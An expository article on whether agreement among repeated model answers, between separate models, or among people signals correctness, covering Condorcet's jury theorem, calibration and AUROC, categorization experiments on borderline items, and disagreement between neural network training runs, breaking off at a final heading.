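# Agreement and self-conflict as signs that a model's prediction is correct

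## Kinds of agreement and how they relate to being right

Predictive models are computer programs that learn from examples to handle new cases, such as labeling a photograph or answering a question. Some of their answers are wrong, and users usually have no answer key to check them against. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs that an answer is correct. Most of these are forms of agreement, such as the model giving the same answer again or a different model giving the same answer.

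A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions in words. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same question. If we ask a model ten times in which year the Marquis de Condorcet published his theorem about juries, it might answer 1785 seven times, 1788 twice and 1794 once. The majority answer, meaning the most frequent one even if it has under half the votes, is then 1785. The model's *self-agreement*, the share of its repeated answers that match the majority answer, is 0.7. Papers mostly call this quantity self-consistency. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) measures it this way, from ten sampled answers per question.

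Three other things are easy to confuse with it. *Inter-model agreement* is when a separately trained model also answers 1785. *Stated confidence* is the figure the first model gives when asked how sure it is, such as "95%", which may be far from 0.7. *Self-contradiction* is when the model accepts claims that exclude each other, such as that Condorcet published before 1787 and, in reply to a separate question, that he published after 1787.

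The correct year is 1785. The ten replies show only that at least three of them are wrong, since they give different years and only one year can be right. If all ten replies had been 1788, self-agreement would have been perfect even though every reply was wrong.

### Measuring the match with the truth

To test whether any of these signs indicates a correct answer, a researcher needs questions with known answers. The simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of answers that are right. A model that gets 150 out of 200 questions right has an accuracy of 75%. Accuracy describes the model's performance on the whole set, not which of the 200 answers to trust. Choosing among them requires a score for each answer, such as its self-agreement or stated confidence, and a score can be good in two different ways.

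*Calibration* is the match between the score and how often answers with that score are right. Of the answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

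ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 28 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

*Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is the share of these bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. A score with no information gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. If three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8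 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, there are six possible bets and only one loses (0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

A model can easily have one of these properties without the other. Grimbly gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and attaches a confidence of 30% to every answer. Its ECE is close to zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one. A second model might give 90 right answers a confidence of 0.52 and 10 wrong ones 0.51. Its AUROC is 1, but its scores are far too low for a model that is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is 0.48 if the two scores fall into separate bins and 0.38 if they share one, so ECE also depends on how the scores are binned.

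AUROC is better than ECE for evaluating self-agreement. The vote share moves in steps of 0.1 with ten samples and can only be 0.5 or 1 with two. There is also no reason for it to equal the probability that the answer is right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC partly for these reasons and partly because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale.

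Sometimes the quantity to predict is a matter of degree, such as the share of people who would count a rug as furniture. There are then no right and wrong answers to pair up, so researchers can use a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Spearman's rank correlation, the most common version, is 0.8 if four items rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by the model's score and 1, 2, 4, 3 by the share of people.

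*Error correlation* (ρ) measures how much more often two predictors fail together than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose two models answer the same 100 yes/no questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, the second model would also fail on about a fifth of the first model's 20 errors, which makes four joint failures. If they fail together on 12 instead, something links their mistakes. Error correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both models fail on exactly the same questions. In this example it is 0.5. When two models both fail on a yes/no question, they have given the same wrong answer, which is called a *shared error*. On questions with more options, they can give different wrong answers.

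### When two models agree

The 0.5 comes from a short piece of algebra, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of models that judge the same claims. Let E₁ be 1 when the first model errs and 0 when it does not, and let E₂ do the same for the second. Their averages are the two error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both err, so its average is the joint error rate. By definition the covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

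covariance = P(both err) − p₁p₂

The variance of a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 is p(1 − p), and a correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Rearranging gives

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint failure rate expected by chance, and the second is what correlation adds. With two error rates of 20% and ρ = 0.5, the sum is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, which gives the 12 joint failures in 100.

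Error rates by themselves leave the overlap wide open. Gorbett and colleagues take one model that errs on 10% of claims and another that errs on 5%. Independent errors coincide on 0.5% of claims, but the overlap could be as large as 5%, if the better model's errors all lie within the worse model's. That is a tenfold range at fixed accuracy. (Even then ρ is only about 0.69, because two models with different error rates cannot fail on exactly the same items.)

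The same formula shows what an agreement is worth. On a yes/no question, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance that an agreement is correct is

P(both right) ÷ (P(both right) + P(both err))

If two independent models are each right 80% of the time, the answers they agree on are right 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, both are right on 72% of questions and both wrong on 12%, and the figure drops to 86%. With ρ = 1, the models are wrong on the same questions, so the answers they agree on are right 80% of the time, the same as for one model alone.

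| Each model's accuracy | Possible wrong answers | Error correlation | How often they agree | How often an agreement is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 80% | 1 | 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 40% | 1 | 0 | 52% | 31% |
| 40% | 99, equally likely | 0 | 16% | 98% |

When the errors of the models with 80% accuracy are more closely linked, the models agree more often, but each agreement adds less evidence that their answer is correct. A high rate of agreement is therefore not in itself a reason to rely on agreement.

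If two models each answer 40% of yes/no questions correctly, independently of each other, they are both right on 16% of questions and both wrong on 36%. When they agree, they are therefore right only 31% of the time, less often than either model alone. If each question instead has 99 equally likely wrong answers, the models are still both wrong on 36% of questions, but they give the same wrong answer on only 1 in 99 of those, or about 0.4% of all questions. They are still both right on 16%, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time.

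The philosopher C. I. Lewis applied this reasoning in 1946 to "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* recounts. Two false witnesses will seldom tell the same story, because each has a great many to choose from. Lewis added that each witness needs some credibility to begin with. A later proof confirmed this by showing that if one report alone doesn't change the probability of the story, no number of independent reports will change it. For example, two models that guess at random among 100 answers are each right 1% of the time, and when they agree they are still right only 1% of the time.

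The assumption that the wrong answers are equally likely matters a great deal. Suppose that each model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer, such as a popular misconception, 50% of the time. The remaining 10% is spread over the other 98 wrong answers. Even if the models answer independently, they will be right only 39% of the time when they agree, slightly less often than one model alone. The number of possible answers matters much less than the number the models actually give.

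The chance that agreeing models are right also depends on which answer they agree on. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) shows that the chance of a verdict being correct depends on how probable it was before anyone voted. If two independent models, each right 80% of the time whether the truth is yes or no, check a list of claims of which only 10% are true, they correctly agree on "true" for 6.4% of the list and wrongly for 3.6%. A joint "true" is therefore right 64% of the time, while a joint "false" is right more than 99% of the time. The 94% from the table is the average over both.

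Contradiction is a much less ambiguous signal because it proves that a model has made an error. Gorbett and colleagues pair the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is true. A model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is also wrong but doesn't contradict itself, so consistency doesn't prove that a model is correct. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of the ten, we can detect those six shared errors without an answer key. If both reject the true claim in the other four, those errors look the same as agreement on the right answer.

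### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classical result about larger groups is the theorem of 1785 from the opening question. In the modern statement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives, a group votes by majority between two alternatives, one of which is correct, under two conditions:

- *Competence*: each voter is right with the same probability, and that probability is above one half.
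- *Independence*: whether one voter is right has no statistical bearing on whether the others are.

The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. Each vote is like a toss of a coin that lands on the right answer with a fixed probability above one half, and over many tosses the share of correct votes settles near that probability.

If three voters are each independently right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time, as List and Goodin (2001) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy*. Adding voters has the opposite effect when each is right less than half the time. If each is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability 0.064 + 0.288 =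 0.352, and a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

Those figures describe majorities in general. Someone who has seen the actual vote knows more. When the three voters at 0.6 are unanimous they are right 77% of the time, and when they split two to one the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than one voter, because the dissenter has cancelled one of the other two. Condorcet had a formula for this. If a is each voter's accuracy, m is the number of votes by which the majority leads, and both alternatives were equally probable beforehand, the majority is right with probability

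aᵐ ÷ (aᵐ + (1 − a)ᵐ)

The strength of the evidence depends only on the lead, not on the proportion of votes. List draws the odd consequence that a vote of 507 to 493 is better evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because a lead of 14 is larger than a lead of 12. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the voters' accuracy is known. A thousand independent voters with an accuracy of 0.6 would almost never split so evenly, so such a split is a reason to doubt the 0.6. For most models and questions, nobody knows the accuracy in advance, so in practice the proportion does carry information.

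The competence condition is weaker when there are more than two options. List and Goodin prove that the right answer is the most likely winner if each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. If each voter chooses the right answer with probability 0.40 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the right answer is the sole winner 41% of the time with 11 voters, 60.5% with 51 and 96.5% with 1,001. A 40% chance is enough here because the errors are split, but the right answer would usually lose to a popular misconception that each voter had a 50% chance of choosing.

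Independence is harder to secure. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against mistaking a secret ballot for statistical independence. Language models from different developers are an obvious concern because much of their training text probably overlaps. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors can even reverse the majority's advantage, and a weak correlation can be enough. Suppose three voters answer ten yes/no questions. All three are right on four questions, and only one is right on each of the other six, with each voter right on two of those. Each voter is then right on six of the ten questions but the majority is right on only four, although the error correlation between any two voters is only about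 0.17.

### Ten answers from one model

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that repeated draws from a fixed model, with the same prompt and settings, can be strictly independent on any given question. They can therefore meet the jury theorem's independence condition but still fail its competence condition, because the chance of a right answer differs from question to question and is below one half on some. The level of agreement doesn't reveal which questions these are. Ten draws on a yes/no question are unanimous in about 35% of trials whether the model gets that question right 90% of the time or 10% of the time, but in the second case they almost always agree on the wrong answer.

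A hypothetical set of questions shows how much this matters. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, so a single draw is right 74% of the time overall. For ten voters with an accuracy of 0.74, Condorcet's formula gives a 99.997% chance that a unanimous answer is right. The actual chance is 80%, because unanimity is equally common on both kinds of question and the model usually gets a fifth of the questions wrong. A unanimous answer from a hundred draws would also be right 80% of the time. Across the whole set, the errors of two draws have a correlation of 0.53, even though the draws are independent on each question.

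In the jury literature, this problem appears as a tension between the theorem's two conditions, independence and competence. If one holds fixed everything the voters have in common, their votes become independent, but in some situations most of them are likely to be wrong. If one averages over situations, the voters look competent, but their errors look correlated. A more cautious version of the theorem, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, assumes only that favourable situations are at least as common as equally unfavourable ones. Larger groups still do better under this version, but their reliability levels off at the share of situations that favour the truth, plus half the share of neutral ones. For the invented model, that ceiling is the 80%. All versions of the theorem also assume that one answer is correct as a matter of fact. This is doubtful for vague categories, such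 as whether a rug is furniture, and there it may only be possible to compare answers with what people say.

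## People sorting borderline items and answering misleading questions

People disagree about whether bookends are furniture, and some who say yes today will say no in a month. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, measured both kinds of disagreement at Princeton University. Thirty students answered 540 yes-or-no questions of the form "is an apple a fruit?" and answered them all again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category, from 1 to 10.

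Over the whole list, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed between the two sessions, according to Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*. The variation came mainly from items of middling typicality, like the bookends. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010), in *A probabilistic threshold model*, give the figures for three possible vehicles:

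| Question | Answered yes | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is a car a vehicle? | 100% | 0% |
| Is a parachute a vehicle? | 52% | 30% |
| Is an apartment a vehicle? | 0% | 0% |

In a 2006 replication, 19% of answers overall went against the majority and people changed 10% of their answers, rates similar to the original study's. For items near the middle of the typicality scale, the rates were about 35% and 18%.

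We can use the parachute figures to roughly separate each student's indecision from differences of opinion between students. If all the students had been equally undecided and had answered afresh each time with a 52% chance of yes, half of them would have changed their answer (2 × 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.50). If they had held different but fixed opinions, none would have changed. The actual figure was 30%, which is what we would expect if each student leaned about 82 to 18 one way or the other, with almost as many leaning towards no as towards yes. A student's second answer would then match their first 70% of the time but match another student's answer only half the time. People who keep giving the same answer on an item like this are therefore showing their own leaning rather than a consensus.

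Some of the changes may also come from people changing their idea of the category. Verheyen, White and Égré had sixty students at KU Leuven categorize 132 mostly borderline items twice, a month apart. In the everyday categories (fish, sports and tools), the students changed 16% of their answers. Someone who thinks a sport needs competition will accept chess and may reject hiking, while someone who thinks it needs physical effort may do the opposite. For each category, a statistical model assigned each student's answers in each session to one of two such patterns. 73% of the students switched patterns in at least one of the six categories. But of the 59 students who changed any answer about sports, only 14 had switched patterns there, so most of them seem to have kept the same idea of a sport and been unsure how strictly to apply it.

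### How typicality predicts disagreement

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the Princeton data for 482 items in 17 categories. If people accept an item when it is similar enough to their idea of the category, the share who say yes should rise steadily with typicality. The share did rise, along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.89. After adjustment for differences between categories, typicality accounted for about 86% of the variation in the share of yes answers.

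Easy items inflate that figure, since anyone can predict that nobody will call a car an animal. Hampton therefore recalculated the correlation using only the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people had accepted, and it was still 0.85. So one group's typicality ratings predict well how another group will split, even on borderline items.

The forecast was far off for 36 items. People accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality ratings would predict, and tomatoes and olives as fruits more often. In these cases, at least some people were probably relying on what they knew of biology rather than appearances.

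Verheyen, Hampton and Storms turn the idea of "similar enough" into a formula. Let β be the item's similarity to the category, θ the similarity that a particular person requires, and α a number that sets how sharply the person distinguishes the two. Then

P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(β − θ)))

When β equals θ, the person says yes half the time, and the chance of a different answer on the next occasion is 50%. If α(β − θ) is 1.5, the probability of yes is 82% and the chance of a reversal is 30%, as with the parachute. If it is 4, the probability of yes is 98% and the chance of a reversal is under 4%. The formula explains why people change their minds about the same items that divide them. An item near most people's thresholds is above some thresholds and below others, so people disagree about it, and each person's own answer is also uncertain.

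### Koriat's self-consistency model

None of this explains how sure people feel. The psychologist Asher Koriat, of the University of Haifa, developed a model of confidence for questions with two possible answers, and Koriat and Sorka (2015), in *The construction of categorization judgments*, applied it to categories. They suppose that people usually have no stored answer to a question such as whether an egg is an animal, and so make one up on the spot from whatever comes to mind. When they asked nine people to write down their thoughts on the egg, the points in favour included that eggs contain DNA and that strict vegans will not eat them. The points against included that eggs cannot breathe and that Jewish dietary law does not count them as meat.

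In the simplest version of the model, a person answers in four steps:

1. Clues come to mind one at a time, at random, from a pool that people with the same background largely share. Each clue favours either yes or no.
2. The person stops after seven clues, or sooner if three in a row favour the same answer.
3. The person gives the answer that most of the clues favour.
4. The person's confidence depends on how far the clues agree. Koriat and Sorka's index is 1 − √(pq), where p and q are the shares of the sampled clues on each side. It is about 0.51 for a split of four to three, 0.65 for six to one and 1 when all the clues agree.

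Suppose that 70% of the clues in the pool favour yes, and ignore the rule about stopping early. About 87% of people who sample seven clues will then draw a majority for yes, and so say yes. The chance of drawing six or seven clues for yes is 32.9%, while the chance of drawing six or seven for no is 0.4%. People who say no have usually drawn four clues for no and three for yes. On average, people who say yes have drawn 5.2 clues for yes, and people who say no have drawn 4.3 for no.

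The minority should therefore feel less sure than the majority, even though nobody in the model knows how anyone else answered. The minority should also be slower, because a one-sided pool soon yields three clues in a row for the majority answer. Both gaps should grow as the pool becomes more one-sided. Likewise, when one person answers repeatedly, they should be less confident in an answer that goes against their usual one, because it comes from an unrepresentative sample of clues.

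In this model, people judge how sure to be by asking, in effect, whether they would give the same answer again. Koriat and Sorka write that "reliability is used as a cue for validity". The cue works only if the clues people draw on favour the correct answer.

### Confidence, consensus and repetition

For their first test, Koriat and Sorka gave 21 native English speakers at the University of Haifa a booklet of 102 items in nine categories. The students circled yes or no and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped one item, the lamprey, because more than half of the students did not know what it was.

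On average, 81% of the students gave the majority answer. They were unanimous about 27 items, and their average confidence was 98 on those items and 87 on the other 74. Across all items, the correlation between the size of the majority and average confidence was 0.72. Where the students disagreed, average confidence was 89 for those who gave the majority answer and 82 for those who gave the minority answer. This gap remained after the researchers rescaled the ratings to remove each person's general tendency to give high or low numbers, so it does not arise merely because confident people tend to choose popular answers.

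The second experiment added repetition. Thirty-three students judged 100 items on a computer seven times, four times in one session and three times a week later. The first round mostly repeated the earlier result:

| | Majority answer | Minority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, first experiment | 89 | 82 |
| Average confidence, second experiment | 85 | 75 |
| Average time to answer, second experiment | 4.3 seconds | 5.2 seconds |

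Over the next six rounds, the students gave the same answer as in the first round 89% of the time. Their average confidence was 90 on questions they answered the same way in all seven rounds and 72 on questions where they changed their answer. On the questions where they changed their answer, students were more confident when they gave their more frequent answer (74) than when they gave the less frequent one (63). This was true of 30 of the 33 students.

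Students' confidence in the first round predicted how often they would repeat an answer, so the link between confidence and repetition is not simply a result of people growing more confident in an answer by repeating it. First answers that a student gave at least three more times had an average confidence of 86, compared with 62 for those given at most twice more.

Students also repeated their answers more often on items where more of them agreed with each other. For each item, Koriat and Sorka calculated how often students repeated their first answer and how many other students had given it. The correlation between the two was 0.81 across the 100 items. This fits the idea of a shared pool, since a pool that mostly favored one answer would lead each person to repeat that answer and different people to agree on it.

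These averages are less useful for judging a single answer. Among one student's first-round answers, confidence had an average correlation of only 0.34 with the share of other students who agreed, and 0.37 with how often the student later repeated the answer. Even students who gave a confidence of 100 sometimes changed their minds later. In the second experiment, the minority was more confident than the majority on 20 of the 85 disputed items. In both experiments, the minority who denied that chess is a sport were more confident than the majority who said it is.

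The experiments support a link between confidence and consensus more firmly than they support the sampling of clues as its mechanism. A threshold account could also explain why two answers to the same question come with different confidence, if people feel surer the further an item lies from their own threshold for accepting it, although Koriat and Sorka argue that rival theories of categorization do not clearly explain this difference. If thresholds follow a bell curve and 80% of people accept an item, the item lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations from the thresholds of those who accept it, but only about 0.6 from the thresholds of those who reject it. The minority would then be less confident even if nobody sampled clues. The same would be true of one person's rarer answers if that person's threshold drifts from day to day. Koriat and Sorka call their own model very rudimentary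 and leave open how clues can lead someone to answer no, since it is unclear what a pool of reasons for a chicken not being a fruit would contain.

Their third experiment manipulated the clues more directly. Thirty-six students judged ten borderline items twice each, after reading a different short passage each time. In one passage about dancing, the reader's sister travels abroad to salsa competitions and hates losing. In the other, the reader's grandfather lives in a nursing home and is loved for his serenity and his dance moves. After reading about the sister, 14% of the students denied that dancing is a sport, compared with 92% after reading about the grandfather.

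Averaged over the ten items, the answer that had been in the minority in the second experiment got 69% of the votes after a background passage of a few sentences designed to encourage it, compared with 38% after a passage designed to encourage the usual answer. Students were also more confident on average when they gave the answer the passage encouraged. After passages that encouraged the usual answer, average confidence was 80 for that answer and 72 for the unusual one. After the opposite passages, it was 72 for the usual answer and 83 for the unusual one.

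### When most people are wrong

The results on categories show that confidence rises with consensus, but it might also rise with accuracy. Separating the two requires questions that have a definite answer and that most people get wrong. Koriat developed the model for general-knowledge questions and for judgments about what people see. On ordinary sets of such questions, confidence and accuracy have a moderate to high positive correlation. Koriat and Sorka describe several studies, covering memory, general knowledge and other tasks, that also included many questions the majority got wrong. Confidence and accuracy rose together on questions that most people got right, but the correlation was consistently negative on those that most people got wrong, so the people who were surest of their answers to those questions were the most likely to be wrong.

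For example, someone who has to choose between Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia, and does not know the answer, might think of Sydney's size, its opera house and the 2000 Olympics. These clues all favour Sydney, and a person who thinks of nothing else will choose it confidently. A person who also remembers a news report from the parliament in Canberra may choose correctly but will feel torn, because most of the clues still favour Sydney.

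The self-consistency model predicts the size of the effect. The table assumes a two-choice question for which 70% of the clues favour one answer and each person draws seven clues. It shows how often people with a given split of clues are right, both when the pool of clues favours the right answer and when it favours the wrong one. The last column is for a set of questions in which the pool favours the wrong answer for one question in ten.

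| Split of clues | How often it occurs | Right if the pool favours the truth | Right if the pool favours the error | Right if one question in ten is misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 32% | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| 5 to 2 | 34% | 93% | 7% | 84% |
| 6 to 1 | 25% | 99% | 1% | 89% |
| 7 to 0 | 8% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 90% |

The more a person's clues agree, the more likely the person is to be right on an ordinary question and wrong on a misleading one. As a predictor of correctness, agreement among clues has an AUROC of 0.79 on the ordinary questions and 0.21 on the misleading ones, equally far above and below chance (0.5). Asking more people a misleading question would not help, because about 87% of them would choose the wrong answer. Condorcet's condition of competence therefore fails, and the majority of a large group would almost certainly be wrong.

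The model leaves out people who know the answer. An Australian does not need to weigh clues about Canberra and will be both right and certain. If enough people like that take part, the negative correlation can weaken or disappear even though most of the others are wrong.

A test full of misleading questions may be unrepresentative. Koriat and Sorka mention that psychologists who take an "ecological" approach believe people's shared knowledge is generally accurate because people have adapted to their surroundings. If so, most questions that people meet in daily life have clues that favour the right answer, and an unusually tricky test understates how well confidence indicates that an answer is correct.

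The strength of this objection depends on the proportion of misleading questions. If half of the questions in the example are misleading, confidence does not help predict which answers are correct (AUROC 0.5). If one in ten is misleading, confidence still predicts correctness fairly well (AUROC 0.66). But about 44% of all errors come from that tenth of the questions, and even people whose clues are unanimous are wrong one time in ten. They cannot tell from their certainty which kind of question they are facing. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the negative correlations as typical of everyday judgment, but certainty is still not a safe sign that a particular answer is correct, especially on a subject where common misconceptions are likely.

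### What "correct" can mean for a fuzzy class

Some of the category questions also have a definite answer if one accepts a biologist's definitions. Biologists class seahorses as fish, and botanists class cucumbers as fruits because they develop from a flower and contain the seeds. Most of the students in Koriat and Sorka's first experiment would not have agreed. The item tables that Koriat and Sorka published include these five questions:

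| Question | Majority answer | Confidence of the majority | Confidence of the minority | Biological answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a shark a fish? | Yes, 16 of 21 | 94 | 82 | Yes |
| Is a tadpole a fish? | No, 17 of 21 | 98 | 93 | No |
| Is a cucumber a fruit? | No, 16 of 21 | 94 | 78 | Yes |
| Is a seahorse a fish? | No, 15 of 21 | 85 | 82 | Yes |
| Is a pumpkin a fruit? | Yes, 12 of 21 | 78 | 91 | Yes |

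By the biological standard, the cucumber is a misleading question, and the five students who got it right were much less sure than the 16 who got it wrong. If "fruit" means what most people call a fruit, the same 16 students were right and their confidence was justified. The evidence about their confidence is identical in both cases, and only the standard has changed. (The pumpkin does not fit the pattern, and with so few people a single item is weak evidence anyway.)

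The majority's answer can serve as the standard for every item, including rugs and bookends, which science does not classify. But using it makes part of the result circular, because if the correct answer is defined as the one most people give, consensus cannot be wrong, and a measure that follows consensus will seem to follow the truth.

The majority answer can also differ between similar groups. In Koriat and Sorka's first experiment, 14 of 21 students said that a rug is not furniture. In the second, 21 of 33 students from the same university said that it is. The majority also flipped on whether a shrimp is a fish, from 16 of 21 against to 19 of 33 in favour. Larger groups would reduce the variation due to chance, but they would not settle which background to assume, and for dancing that made the difference between 14% and 92%.

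An expert definition avoids the circularity, since everyone's answer could be wrong under it. It is a reasonable standard for fish or fruits, as long as the question is about biology. However, many people do not use the words that way. Hampton describes an earlier experiment about an animal that had two zebra parents but looked and behaved like a horse after a special diet. Only a third of the participants judged it to be a zebra.

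People also seem to believe that categories have technical definitions, even when they don't know what those definitions are. Hampton asked 20 students at the University of Chicago to mark items that were members of a category "only technically speaking" and items that were "technically speaking" not members. In the fish category, sharks, stingrays, seahorses, lampreys and tadpoles got both labels. Across all the possible fish, items that got one label more often also tended to get the other more often, with a correlation of 0.59. If the students had shared a technical definition, items that often got one label should seldom have got the other. Hampton suggests that the students may have used the labels merely to signal a borderline case, or may have thought there was a technical answer but not known it well enough to apply it.

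Experts can also have different purposes, and they can change their definitions. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato is a vegetable for tax purposes, reasoning that the law should follow the word's ordinary meaning rather than its botanical one. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted new criteria for planets that excluded Pluto, which Verheyen, White and Égré use as an example of how even scientific categories can change. Anyone who said in 2005 that Pluto was a planet was right by the criteria of the time, but neither their confidence nor the number of people who agreed was evidence about a definition that astronomers had yet to adopt.

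For some items there may be no correct answer. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) defines a vague concept as one whose category has no clearly defined boundary. Philosophers call it faultless disagreement when two people apply such a concept differently and neither has made a mistake. On this view, the student who calls a parachute a vehicle and the student who denies it are both competent speakers of English, and no further fact about parachutes would show that one of them is wrong. Likewise, a person who says yes one month and no the next has not necessarily made a mistake either time.

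Context can change which answer most people give, as the passages about dancing show, but it does not seem to remove the disagreement. There is little evidence so far that people would agree about rugs if they knew whether the purpose was to decorate a room or to fill in an insurance form. In Koriat and Sorka's third experiment, 24% to 31% of answers went against the majority when students had a passage to read, depending on the type of passage, compared with 32% when a different group answered without one. The difference was not statistically significant, although it was based on only nine items. Hampton also reports a study in which detailed scenarios did not change the levels of disagreement or inconsistency.

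Even when an item has no correct label, an estimate of how many people will say yes to it can be accurate or inaccurate. About half of the Princeton students accepted a parachute as a vehicle and all of them accepted a car, and typicality ratings from a separate group of students predict such differences well. A researcher can test an estimate that 52% of people will say yes by asking a new group. For an item like the parachute, a unanimous yes from a small panel would be a poor estimate of what people in general say, even though no member of the panel had given a wrong answer.

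## Two training runs of the same network

A researcher can train the same neural network twice from scratch. A neural network is a program whose answers depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them gradually as the program works through labeled examples in random order. Two runs with the same design and the same examples therefore produce slightly different networks, which give different answers to some new questions. A researcher can count how often the two networks disagree without knowing the correct answers.

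In the early 2020s, researchers found that this rate of disagreement is often close to each network's error rate. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported a version of this in 2020, after training pairs of models on two separate sets of examples and comparing their answers on new ones. Two models that each get 10% of the new examples wrong could disagree on anything from 0% (if they make identical mistakes) to 20% (if their mistakes never coincide), but the disagreement rate nearly equaled the error rate, both for neural networks and for older kinds of model such as decision trees.

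Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this remains roughly true when both networks learn from the same examples, even though one would expect such networks to make much the same mistakes and so disagree less. The researchers trained residual, convolutional and fully connected networks on small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and images of house numbers (SVHN). The table gives their averages over 100 residual networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

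| What differed between the two runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When both networks trained on the same images, disagreement understated the error by about a tenth. In other experiments with shared training images, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. The disagreement rate varied little from one pair of networks to the next, so a single pair was usually enough for an estimate. Disagreement also tracked the small changes in error from making the networks wider or deeper.

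### Why disagreement can equal error

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the runs, taken together, are calibrated. This means that of all the images that 80% of runs label "cat", 80% are cats, and likewise for every other share and every other class.

Suppose 80% of runs label each of 100 images "cat" and the other 20% label it "dog". The probability that two randomly chosen runs disagree about an image is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, because either run can answer "cat" while the other answers "dog". If the runs are calibrated, 80 of the images are cats and 20 are dogs. A randomly chosen run mislabels a cat 20% of the time and a dog 80% of the time, so its error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The two sums are the same because, under calibration, the true labels are distributed like the answers of one more run.

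The general proof takes one more step. Let qₖ be the share of runs that give answer k for a particular image. Two runs disagree about that image with probability

Σ qₖ(1 − qₖ)

where the sum is over all the classes. Now take all the images for which the share answering k is some number q. By calibration, a fraction q of them really belong to class k, and a run gets each of those wrong with probability 1 − q. Errors on images of class k therefore contribute q(1 − q) per image, which is also what class k contributes to the disagreement. Adding up over all shares and classes gives the same total for both.

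The 0.32 is the error rate of a single run. The majority vote across runs is "cat" for all 100 images and is wrong for 20 of them, so disagreement between runs would overstate the error rate of the majority vote.

Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement is higher than error on many images and lower on many others, and that the differences cancel out over the whole dataset. This rules out a simpler explanation they had considered, in which every run gets the easy images right and guesses at random on the hard ones, because disagreement would then equal error on each image. In the example, too, disagreement is 32% on every image, while the error rate is 20% on each cat and 80% on each dog.

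### Agreed answers can still be wrong

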